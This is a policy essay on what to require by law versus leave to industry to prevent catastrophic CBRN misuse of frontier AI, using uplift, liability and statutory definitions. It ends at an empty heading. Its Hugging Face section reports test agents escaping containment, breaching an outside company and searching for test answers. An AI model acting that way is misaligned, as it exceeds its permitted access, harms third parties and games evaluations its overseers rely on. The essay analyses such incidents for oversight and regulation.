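# Preventing catastrophic misuse of frontier AI: what to require by law and what to leave to industry

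## Catastrophic misuse and the meaning of uplift

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can draft a letter or fix a computer program can also explain a laboratory procedure, so people worry that it could help someone make a weapon. Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

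The weapons at issue are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recounts that a 2023 White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to building them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice build such weapons. It also notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such company practices into law. How far the law should go depends on what kind of harm it aims to prevent and how much a model adds to the existing danger.

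### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse means that an AI system helps a person cause harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the word this way for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Misuse is catastrophic when it causes mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, though the exact figures differ from law to law.

In an accident, unlike in misuse, nobody intends the harm. For example, a model invents a legal precedent, gives bad medical advice or writes code with a security hole, and someone relies on it. Biologists make a similar distinction between biosafety, which concerns accidental exposure in legitimate research, and biosecurity, which concerns the deliberate or unauthorised making and release of harmful agents.

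Loss of control is a different problem. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that experts disagree widely about whether this could happen. A related but much milder incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the lesson that sealed-off computing environments cannot be the only means of containing highly capable models. Checking customers' identities is a sensible measure against a would-be poisoner, but it would not have prevented this break-in.

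The categories overlap. If an amateur sets out to make a pathogen and infects the neighbours by mistake, that is both misuse and an accident. Still, the main question in misuse is what a person with a bad purpose can do with the model that they could not do before.

### From intention to attack

A mass-casualty attack involves four broad stages: planning, acquiring materials, production and delivery. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use six stages (ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery, evasion) and identify the main type of barrier at each. Information is the main barrier only at ideation. The later barriers are physical obstacles, institutions that watch for attacks, and the need for tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down.

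An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of overall success is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at the stages before it. If the chances were, to use invented numbers, 50% for planning, 20% for acquiring materials, 10% for production and 10% for delivery, the product would be 0.1%. A model that helped only with planning could raise it to at most 0.2%, by making planning certain to succeed. If the same model also raised production from 10% to 30%, the product would reach 0.6%, six times the original 0.1%, because gains at different stages multiply.

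Knowledge is only one barrier. In laboratory biology, skill is often the larger obstacle for an untrained person, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The trials so far are roughly consistent with this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of work done on computers, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But a trial with 153 people working in a laboratory found no significant gain from AI in completed tasks.

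Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis according to which the field overstates the tacit-knowledge barrier and current models can already guide a user accurately through demanding laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues raise two further doubts. First, some stages can be passed by more than one route, which raises the overall chance of success. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. Second, laboratory automation and AI design tools are turning some physical and practical obstacles into informational ones, which models can help with. They accept that the later stages hold attackers back now, but they want someone to keep checking that this remains true. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly concedes that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a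 barrier, though not an absolute one.

### Three kinds of attacker

"Novice" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model could explain scattered literature to such a person, put the steps in the right order and help when a step fails. The person would still have to do the work by hand, and Chan and colleagues expect that to remain a constraint on lone actors.

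Someone with a relevant degree asks better questions than a novice and notices when an answer is wrong. A model can give a specialist in a neighbouring field knowledge he lacks for the project, while for a specialist in the right field it mostly adds speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Groups can also pool skills and equipment to put information into practice. Insiders are a particular worry because their authorised access can get them past checks that would stop a stranger.

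State programmes already have specialists, money and laboratories, so a model improves their chances by a smaller proportion. Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with its own advanced infrastructure and data. A state may also be able to train its own model, to which a company's rules for its customers would not apply. But the gap between states and other actors may be shrinking. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that abilities once limited to state-sponsored programmes are increasingly available to new actors because of AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation.

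Company thresholds roughly follow this ladder. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that can help novices make known biological or chemical threats. Its "Critical" level covers models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without people. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, and rated it High for biological and chemical risk, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Anterola and colleagues place state programmes with novel weapons above the scope of these thresholds.

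*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against worrying about novices first. Novices did not carry out the 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway, which was the work of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, or the 2001 anthrax mailings in the US. People with some expertise will also get dangerous help from a model before novices do, so a developer that waits for signs of novice uplift will be late to notice that help.

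The second argument is better than the first. If expertise has been the barrier, past attackers would be experts, and we cannot infer from their record who would attempt an attack once that barrier is gone. But the point about timing holds whether or not expertise has been the barrier, and it counts against any framework that tests only novices. Bengio and colleagues leave open who gains most.

### Why biological weapons get most attention

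Because an infectious agent copies itself, a small release can reach people the attacker never came near, and the harm need not be proportional to the amount produced. OpenAI says it puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological threats are potentially more severe. It says the worst case, a new agent that often kills and spreads easily, could cause millions of deaths. The materials are also hard to police because weapons work and ordinary medical research use much of the same equipment and supplies. However, Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed that it worked.

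Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person. Their harm depends on how much the attacker makes and how well he delivers it, so a larger attack requires more material and more handling, which create more chances to get caught. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a great deal of money, and its subway attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a pandemic would.

A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry use suitable sources, and the engineering is less demanding than for the other three types of weapon, but the likely result is contamination, fear and a very expensive clean-up, with fewer immediate deaths. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but it needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either requires an industrial plant, which few states have and which good advice from a chatbot does not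 provide.

OpenAI accordingly lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, outside the group that it tests most closely, and mentions the difficulty of handling classified information. Other schemes treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, including *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers scenarios with at least 100 casualties. Some of the attention to biology also reflects how much it has been studied. Chemical risks have had fewer evaluations, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so there is less evidence about them.

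### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have, such as search engines, textbooks, online forums and older AI models. A model may provide no uplift when it gives someone an alarming procedure that is also on the first page of search results. Finding the mistake in someone's failed experiment can provide a lot of uplift, even if the model reveals no secret information.

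Whether a model provides uplift then depends on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. OpenAI's framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Another developer's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's new model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download.

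The last comparison usefully measures what this release adds to what is already available, but it cannot show by itself that either model is harmless. A moving baseline can also hide accumulated risk. If each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance by 20% over the one before, no single release looks dramatic, but after the fifth the chance is about two and a half times what it was at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). A fixed baseline such as 2021 captures this accumulation, but it also attributes to each new model help that people could already get elsewhere, and it grows more artificial every year.

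How much help a user gets also depends on the version of the model, even when the underlying ability is the same. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On one set of biological-risk questions, it refused 9.4% while Astra refused 29.2%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae.

### Small percentages and many attempts

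If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the relative uplift is 2x and the absolute gain is one percentage point. Either figure can mislead on its own. Going from 40% to 41% is also a gain of one point, but the relative uplift is only 1.025x, while going from 0.001% to 0.01% is a tenfold uplift that leaves success very unlikely. For this reason, the estimation procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a check of both the ratio and the difference.

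Neither figure gives the total risk, which Anterola and colleagues write as

Risk = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the expected harm from a success. With ten attempts a year, the move from 1% to 2% raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.2. With a thousand attempts it raises the number from 10 to 20. The model and the 2x are the same in both cases, but the second world has ten extra attacks a year and the first has one extra attack in ten years.

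Which kind of attacker matters most also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 1,000 novices each have a 0.01% chance of success and five trained groups each have a 5% chance. Doubling the novices' chance adds 0.1 expected attacks. Raising the groups' chance to 8%, an uplift of only 1.6x, adds 0.15. With ten times as many novices, doubling their chance would add more than the groups' uplift. A model may also raise N if people who would have given up at the first obstacle now think the project is feasible. If ten attempts at 1% become thirty at 2%, expected attacks rise sixfold, but a trial that measures only success rates would show an uplift of 2x.

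Anterola and colleagues put the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so N, P and H all have to come from expert judgement, with no record to check it against. The formula is useful for seeing what an argument leaves out, but a precise estimate of expected deaths from a given model deserves suspicion.

### Voluntary measures, legal duties and the forms between

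A voluntary measure is a step that a company chooses to take and can drop without breaking the law. In November 2026 OpenAI described two such measures. It had paused some internal training, and it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its own safety standards. A company that writes its own standards can also rewrite them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. No outsider has to agree to a rewrite, though it may well make the rules stricter. Restraint also sets a company back while its rivals may be doing less. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards.

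A legal duty is an obligation that a statute or regulation imposes, with a court or authority that can penalise a breach.

Many arrangements fall between legal requirements and industry self-regulation, and they differ in who writes the rules and who can punish violations. When a law requires a company to publish and follow a safety framework, the company writes most of the content and the state can punish violations. Anterola and colleagues name the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that increasingly require such frameworks. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, by contrast, governments helped set out what companies should promise, including thresholds for intolerable risk, but attached no penalty. A government can also write safety terms into a purchase contract, which binds only the companies that want the sale, or offer some legal protection to firms that follow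 an industry standard.

A voluntary commitment can be stricter than a legal requirement. A statute may require only a published document. OpenAI's voluntary framework of April 2025 was much stricter on paper. If a model reached the Critical level, the company was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

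## Deciding what to require by law and what to leave to industry

A law requiring a company to fix a fault in its product adds little if the company already has its own reasons to fix it. The case for narrow regulation is that this applies to most everyday failures of AI models, but not to a model helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

### Customers and third parties

Suppose a hospital pays for an AI service that goes down twice a week. The hospital complains and eventually switches to another seller, so the first seller loses money because its service is bad. Now suppose the service helps one of its users make a nerve agent. The people poisoned by it aren't customers, so they can't switch to another seller, and the seller's other customers may have no complaint about the product.

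An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A post for the Institute for Law & AI describes externalities as the primary market failure in AI risk, because developers and their customers get most of the benefits while third parties who had no say bear most of the risk.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt others. When customers are the victims, competition and reputation can partly replace lawsuits, because people pay less for a product that they expect to harm them. This works less well when buyers cannot judge how safe the product is. Software buyers also have little bargaining power. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that developers sell software as is and disclaim all liability in contracts that consumers cannot negotiate.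 The market therefore protects customers imperfectly, though they can at least stop using the product.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

Third parties can still sue, and a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to prevent that harm even without a safety law. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four things that decide whether lawsuits or rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

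Developers and the government each have part of the knowledge needed to stop AI from being used to build weapons. Developers know their models best, but OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concedes that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence and weapons expertise. Victims of an attack would also find it hard to win a lawsuit, because they would have to show that a particular model made a difference, when the attacker probably also used textbooks and search engines, and perhaps a second company's model. Lawsuits cost less to run than regulation, since nobody has to go to court until something goes wrong, but the saving is small compared with the harm from a successful attack.

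That leaves the ability to pay, which Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses in detail. A firm is judgment-proof when it owns less than it would owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Society is best off when the firm chooses the x that minimises

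x + p(x)L

But a firm with assets y, where y is less than L, can lose only y. If it cares only about its average costs, it minimises

x + p(x)y

Extra care therefore saves the firm less than it saves society, and the firm takes too little.

If a firm's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the firm is worth $50 billion, a court can take no more than that, so the firm's expected payment is at most $50 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million a year would therefore save society $1 billion a year but save the firm at most $50 million, and the firm would reject it if lawsuits were its only concern. The firm would have to be worth at least $200 billion for the threat of lawsuits alone to justify the expense. Society would benefit even if the precaution removed only a little over a fifth of the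 risk.

Trout doubts that this is the main problem with the largest AI companies. Using 2025 figures, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He also concludes that many startups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, might manage it by raising more money. But the harm in the example is $1 trillion, and Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions each, so a judgment for the full amount could exceed what even they own.

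He also guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. That seems right, and it makes the calculation above a poor predictor of what any particular company will do, since companies care about future profits and survival as well as their current assets. But Trout also finds other pressures in the industry, including a race for market share, safety research that competitors can copy for free, and overconfident founders. These also lead companies to neglect rare disasters, so the case for rules does not depend on judgment-proofness alone.

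A safety rule avoids this problem because the state can punish a missing precaution before any disaster happens. If inspectors always notice that the $200 million precaution is missing, a fine above $200 million is enough to make the firm buy it. If they notice half the time, the fine must exceed $400 million, which a $50 billion firm can still pay. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million. A firm that saves $200 million by skipping the precaution can treat that as a minor business expense, so the law has to rely on publicity and on companies' general willingness to obey it.

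Rules can also fail, because regulators may not know what to require. In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, either liability or regulation can work better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one.

### Five questions for sorting measures

Several questions help decide whether to require a measure by law or leave it to industry. Who is harmed if it fails? Can buyers judge the quality? Can the firm pay for the damage? Is good practice settled enough to write down? Can one company undo the benefit of everyone else's efforts by ignoring the measure?

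| Measure | Who bears the harm | Can buyers see the quality? | Can the firm pay? | Is good practice settled? | Does one defector undo the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Factual accuracy | Mostly customers | Partly | Usually | Partly | No |
| Ordinary product security | Customers and people whose data they hold | Poorly | Usually | Largely | No |
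| Protection of model weights | Mostly third parties | No | Not after a catastrophe | Partly | Largely, if the stolen model is as capable as the rest |
| Bioweapons testing | Third parties | No | Not after a catastrophe | No | Largely, if its model is as capable as the rest |

Uptime should be left to contracts. Accuracy is less simple, because a lawyer who relies on a precedent invented by an AI harms his client as well as himself. But the lawyer already has a professional duty to check, and the losses are usually small enough for courts to handle.

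Ordinary product security is the most awkward case because buyers can rarely inspect it, and a breach can expose people who never chose the supplier. Still, large customers and insurers know roughly what to ask for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard in the 2010s. Contracts, insurance and general data-protection law seem adequate without a special law for frontier models.

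The same security staff may also guard the model weights, but the stakes are different. A company has some reason to protect its weights because they are a valuable asset. If they are stolen, the company's loss is only commercial, but the thief can endanger the public by running the model without the company's safeguards. The company will protect the weights in proportion to its own potential loss, so its security may be far too weak.

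The case for a legal duty to test AI models is clearest for bioweapons, but the methods for that testing are also the least settled. Someone who buys a writing assistant gains almost nothing from knowing that its maker tested it for help with pathogens, so customers are unlikely to pay for the test. And if four companies block dangerous requests while a fifth does not, an attacker can use the fifth. A law can put all five under the same duty, at least where it has jurisdiction. But experts still disagree about how to test, so writing today's procedure into a statute would be a mistake. The law can require companies to test and to disclose their methods and results, and leave the procedure to guidance that is easier to change.

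### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face makes it harder to separate weapons, which the law covers, from reliability, which companies handle. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills in July with some safeguards reduced. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into outside systems. A research model for internal use only was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test, with no malicious intent.

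CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the agent behaviour to more than two months before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI failed to contain its own test, and nobody misused a model. But the victim was an outsider, and no customer could have checked the test environment and taken their business elsewhere. Trout had already given a more serious version as an example of a catastrophic accident, in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. OpenAI can presumably pay for the damage to Hugging Face, so a lawsuit might be an adequate remedy for an incident of this size, but it would not be if a more capable model escaped and disabled hospitals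 across a country.

The incident justifies legally requiring some reliability work, namely the containment of models during dangerous tests, but it gives no reason to regulate uptime or ordinary factual mistakes. It also shows that a law covering only released products would be too narrow, because the danger was greater inside the company, where the safeguards were weaker. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states in a heading that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

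OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published the month before the break-in, would require companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording could exclude an incident caused mainly by an internal model, although the proposal would also have outside assessors examine highly capable models used internally.

The law could also require independent investigations. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the earlier weeks in which the warning signs appeared. METR has proposed a fuller inquiry into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,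 METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A company that invites its own investigators can choose which dates they examine, and a law could prevent that.

### Regulating a broader range of harms

One objection to a narrow law is that it focuses on disasters that have not happened, while AI systems already harm people in ordinary ways. Like a catastrophe, a biased hiring tool or a convincing fraud hurts people who never bought the product, which is a good reason for the law to address these problems too.

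Different AI risks can be covered by separate laws. How much a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer who uses it, and an employment regulator is better placed to judge that than a team of weapons experts. A narrow federal law does damage if it preempts, or displaces, state laws on other subjects. OpenAI wants a federal law to displace state laws on the same frontier risks, while leaving states free to act on matters such as youth protection and the environment. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would allow preemption only if the federal law met a list of minimum conditions. Even then, obeying the federal law would not make a company immune from lawsuits.

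ARI also complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A narrow law could address this complaint, because legislators can limit a law to a few catastrophic risks and still make its requirements strict.

### Liability and insurance instead of rules

Insurance could in principle solve the judgment-proof problem. A firm would pay for the risk in advance through annual premiums, which would be lower if the insurer could see that the firm was careful. But a firm with too few assets to pay for a disaster has little reason to buy full cover, because part of the premium would go towards losses it would never have to bear itself, so the government would have to make insurance compulsory.

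Whether compulsory insurance makes firms more careful depends on what insurers can observe. In Shavell's 1986 model, firms required to insure fully take the right amount of care if the insurer can see how careful they are, and none if it cannot. A nuclear operator whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its staff may train them less once it is insured. An AI insurer would have to judge whether a test of a model's bioweapons capabilities was any good, which is hard even for specialists.

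Trout, who works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund his research, thinks a carefully designed insurance mandate could work. It would apply only to catastrophic risks and encourage developers to form a specialist insurer, ideally one they own jointly. His $20 billion ceiling would still cover only 2% of a trillion-dollar harm. He also limits his argument to accidents, since attackers cannot insure their own attacks. It is unclear how far his argument extends to a developer whose poor safeguards let an attacker through.

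Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurance also depends on the threat of lawsuits, because a company that owes its victims nothing has little to insure. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2025 criticise a draft report by the Joint California Policy Working Group for suggesting that insurance without liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, use the record of cyber insurance to argue against relying on either liability or insurance.

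Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* supports liability but accepts that ordinary damages fail when a disaster would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. It proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. These would have to come from smaller cases that the company survives. Suppose the firm in the earlier example averages one minor incident every ten years from the same carelessness that could cause the catastrophe. Damages of $10 billion per incident would cost it an average of $1 billion a year, which matches the expected harm.

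This might work for failures like the Hugging Face break-in, where a limited incident gives warning of a worse one. It works less well for bioweapons, because there may be no minor incident before the catastrophe, and a court would have to estimate damages for a disaster that had not occurred. Liability is worth keeping for the cases it can address, but it cannot replace a duty to test.

### Resilience instead of model rules

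Another view is that governments should focus on surviving attacks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues set out a programme for biological threats that includes monitoring for outbreaks, tracing attackers, improving the medical response and strengthening supply chains. These measures help against natural pandemics and against attackers who use a foreign model or no model, which rules for American developers cannot do.

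In the formula Risk = N × P × H, safeguards on models mainly reduce the chance of success, P, while a faster medical response reduces the harm, H. Halving either one halves the risk, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. This is a good reason to pay for resilience, but not to drop the model rules, unless the two compete for the same money or political attention. Resilience also takes time to build, and the public pays for most of it, whereas the company that creates the risk pays for testing required by law. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues do not treat resilience and model rules as alternatives either, and their chapter on prevention covers general-purpose AI models.

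### Too early, or too favourable to incumbents

Critics of early regulation argue that nobody yet knows which rules would work, and that a bad rule can outlast the technology it was written for. Methods for testing whether AI models could help someone build bioweapons are still unsettled, which supports their argument. But the objection applies much more strongly to detailed technical standards than to requirements to test and report, which would help regulators learn which rules work. Waiting for conclusive evidence is also risky because that evidence might come from a successful attack.

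The government can intervene even without a statute. According to ARI, federal officials effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which ARI describes as a de facto licensing scheme. Companies might reasonably prefer written rules to such requests.

The worry that regulation favors incumbents is harder to answer. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $100 million. Financial requirements can be worse. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that they can keep firms with few assets out of an activity altogether. In an example from his 1986 paper, a chemical plant has expected losses of only $100,000, but a rule that its owner must hold $2 million would exclude people who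 could easily cover those expected losses.

It is also fair to be suspicious when a market leader asks for regulation. OpenAI says that its proposal should not lock today's industry structure into law, but the company would gain from one federal standard in place of several state ones. Exempting small developers of less capable models removes much of the burden with little loss of safety. Exempting a small company that builds a frontier model would be riskier, because its model could do as much harm as a large company's and it would be less able to pay for the damage. The judgment-proof argument applies most strongly to such companies. Public help with the cost of testing would be a safer way to keep them in the market.

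## Defining the risks, models and companies covered

The reach of a law on catastrophic misuse depends on which risks it lists, how much harm must be at stake, and which models and developers it covers. A gap in any one of these can leave a dangerous model unregulated. For example, a law that lists every kind of weapon still does not apply to a model below its size threshold.

### The Senate framework of 2024

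In April 2024 a group of US senators proposed a law, which Congress did not pass, to address only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from AI. According to AGORA's copy of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the law would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would have needed a licence before releasing a covered model, and the licensing body would have looked only at safeguards against the four threats.

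The proposal set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, so only the kind of threat would have kept the law narrow. The senators saw that a specialised biology model could be dangerous, but the law would have covered one only if its training used an enormous amount of computing. They took the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and later American laws have kept it.

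### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 does set a size of harm. In the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

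- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count as well as deaths. The Tokyo subway attack killed far fewer than 50 people, so whether a similar attack would qualify depends on how badly it injured the survivors. A radiological weapon might kill hardly anyone and still qualify because of the cost of the contamination. The words "single incident" narrow the definition. If a model helped 30 poisoners who each harmed ten people in separate attacks, the 300 victims would not amount to a catastrophe in the legal sense.

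SB 53 also has a gap on hacking. The first route covers only the four traditional kinds of weapon, and the second doesn't apply when a criminal uses a model to plan and direct a cyberattack, because the criminal is overseeing the model. The law therefore covers a model that attacks a power grid by itself more clearly than one that helps a person do it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, copy California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms this for New York, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same routes and figures.

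The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, keeps the figures but adds cyber weapons to the first route. This closes the gap for hackers who direct the model themselves.

The EU covers a much wider range of risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules, finds that the EU regime adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The harms it covers include disrupted infrastructure and environmental damage. A single risk assessment must therefore cover both nerve agents and mass manipulation.

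### The definitions side by side

The remaining proposal is the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, mainly for the US federal government. The state laws share a row because their figures are identical. The EU row combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply.

| Law or proposal | Listed risks | Size of harm | Training compute | Revenue or spending test |
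|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | None for basic duties; more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year for the full duties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, and societal risks such as large-scale manipulation | No fixed figure | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP; regulator can add models below it | None |
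| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | CBRN and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | None for basic duties. Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All figures cover 36 months |
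| Anthropic, June 2026 | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research that could worsen these | In line with SB 53 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue a year, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

The figures in the last column measure different things. The states count all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would be a "large" developer. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, but a company can also qualify on spending alone. The FRONTIER Act requires companies to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Its figures cover three years, so $1 billion averages about $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's spending figure.

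The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers, and each higher tier carries the duties of those below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer with basic duties. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts accredited universities in the state that do academic research on AI. The exemption probably makes little difference for now, because few universities could afford to train a model of this size.

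### Help that is already public

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all apply the idea that only uplift matters, by excluding the risk from information that anyone can already find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a model that its developer trains on broad data for general use, such as the one behind a chatbot. Without this exclusion, a company might have to treat a model's knowledge of an ordinary chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk.

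The words "other than a foundation model" stop a developer from defending its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. If that defence worked, once one company had released a model that gives dangerous help, every later company could use that release as an excuse.

However, the exclusion is about information, while a model can also help by organizing scattered public facts and correcting a user's mistakes. A developer could argue that the exclusion still applies because each fact was already accessible. The better reading is that it does not, because the assembled and corrected plan is not accessible anywhere "in a substantially similar form". The statutes do not say this explicitly, so a regulator should clarify it in guidance before a court has to decide.

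The state laws cover "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers assistance "that is not publicly available". Dropping the expert standard is an improvement, because a novice may need only the help that a competent technician could give. But this part of the bill lacks the words about foundation models. If anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same help, a developer could claim that the help is publicly available and that its own model therefore poses no catastrophic risk. A court might read the two provisions together and reject the claim, but adding the missing words would be safer.

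### The weapons missing from Anthropic's list

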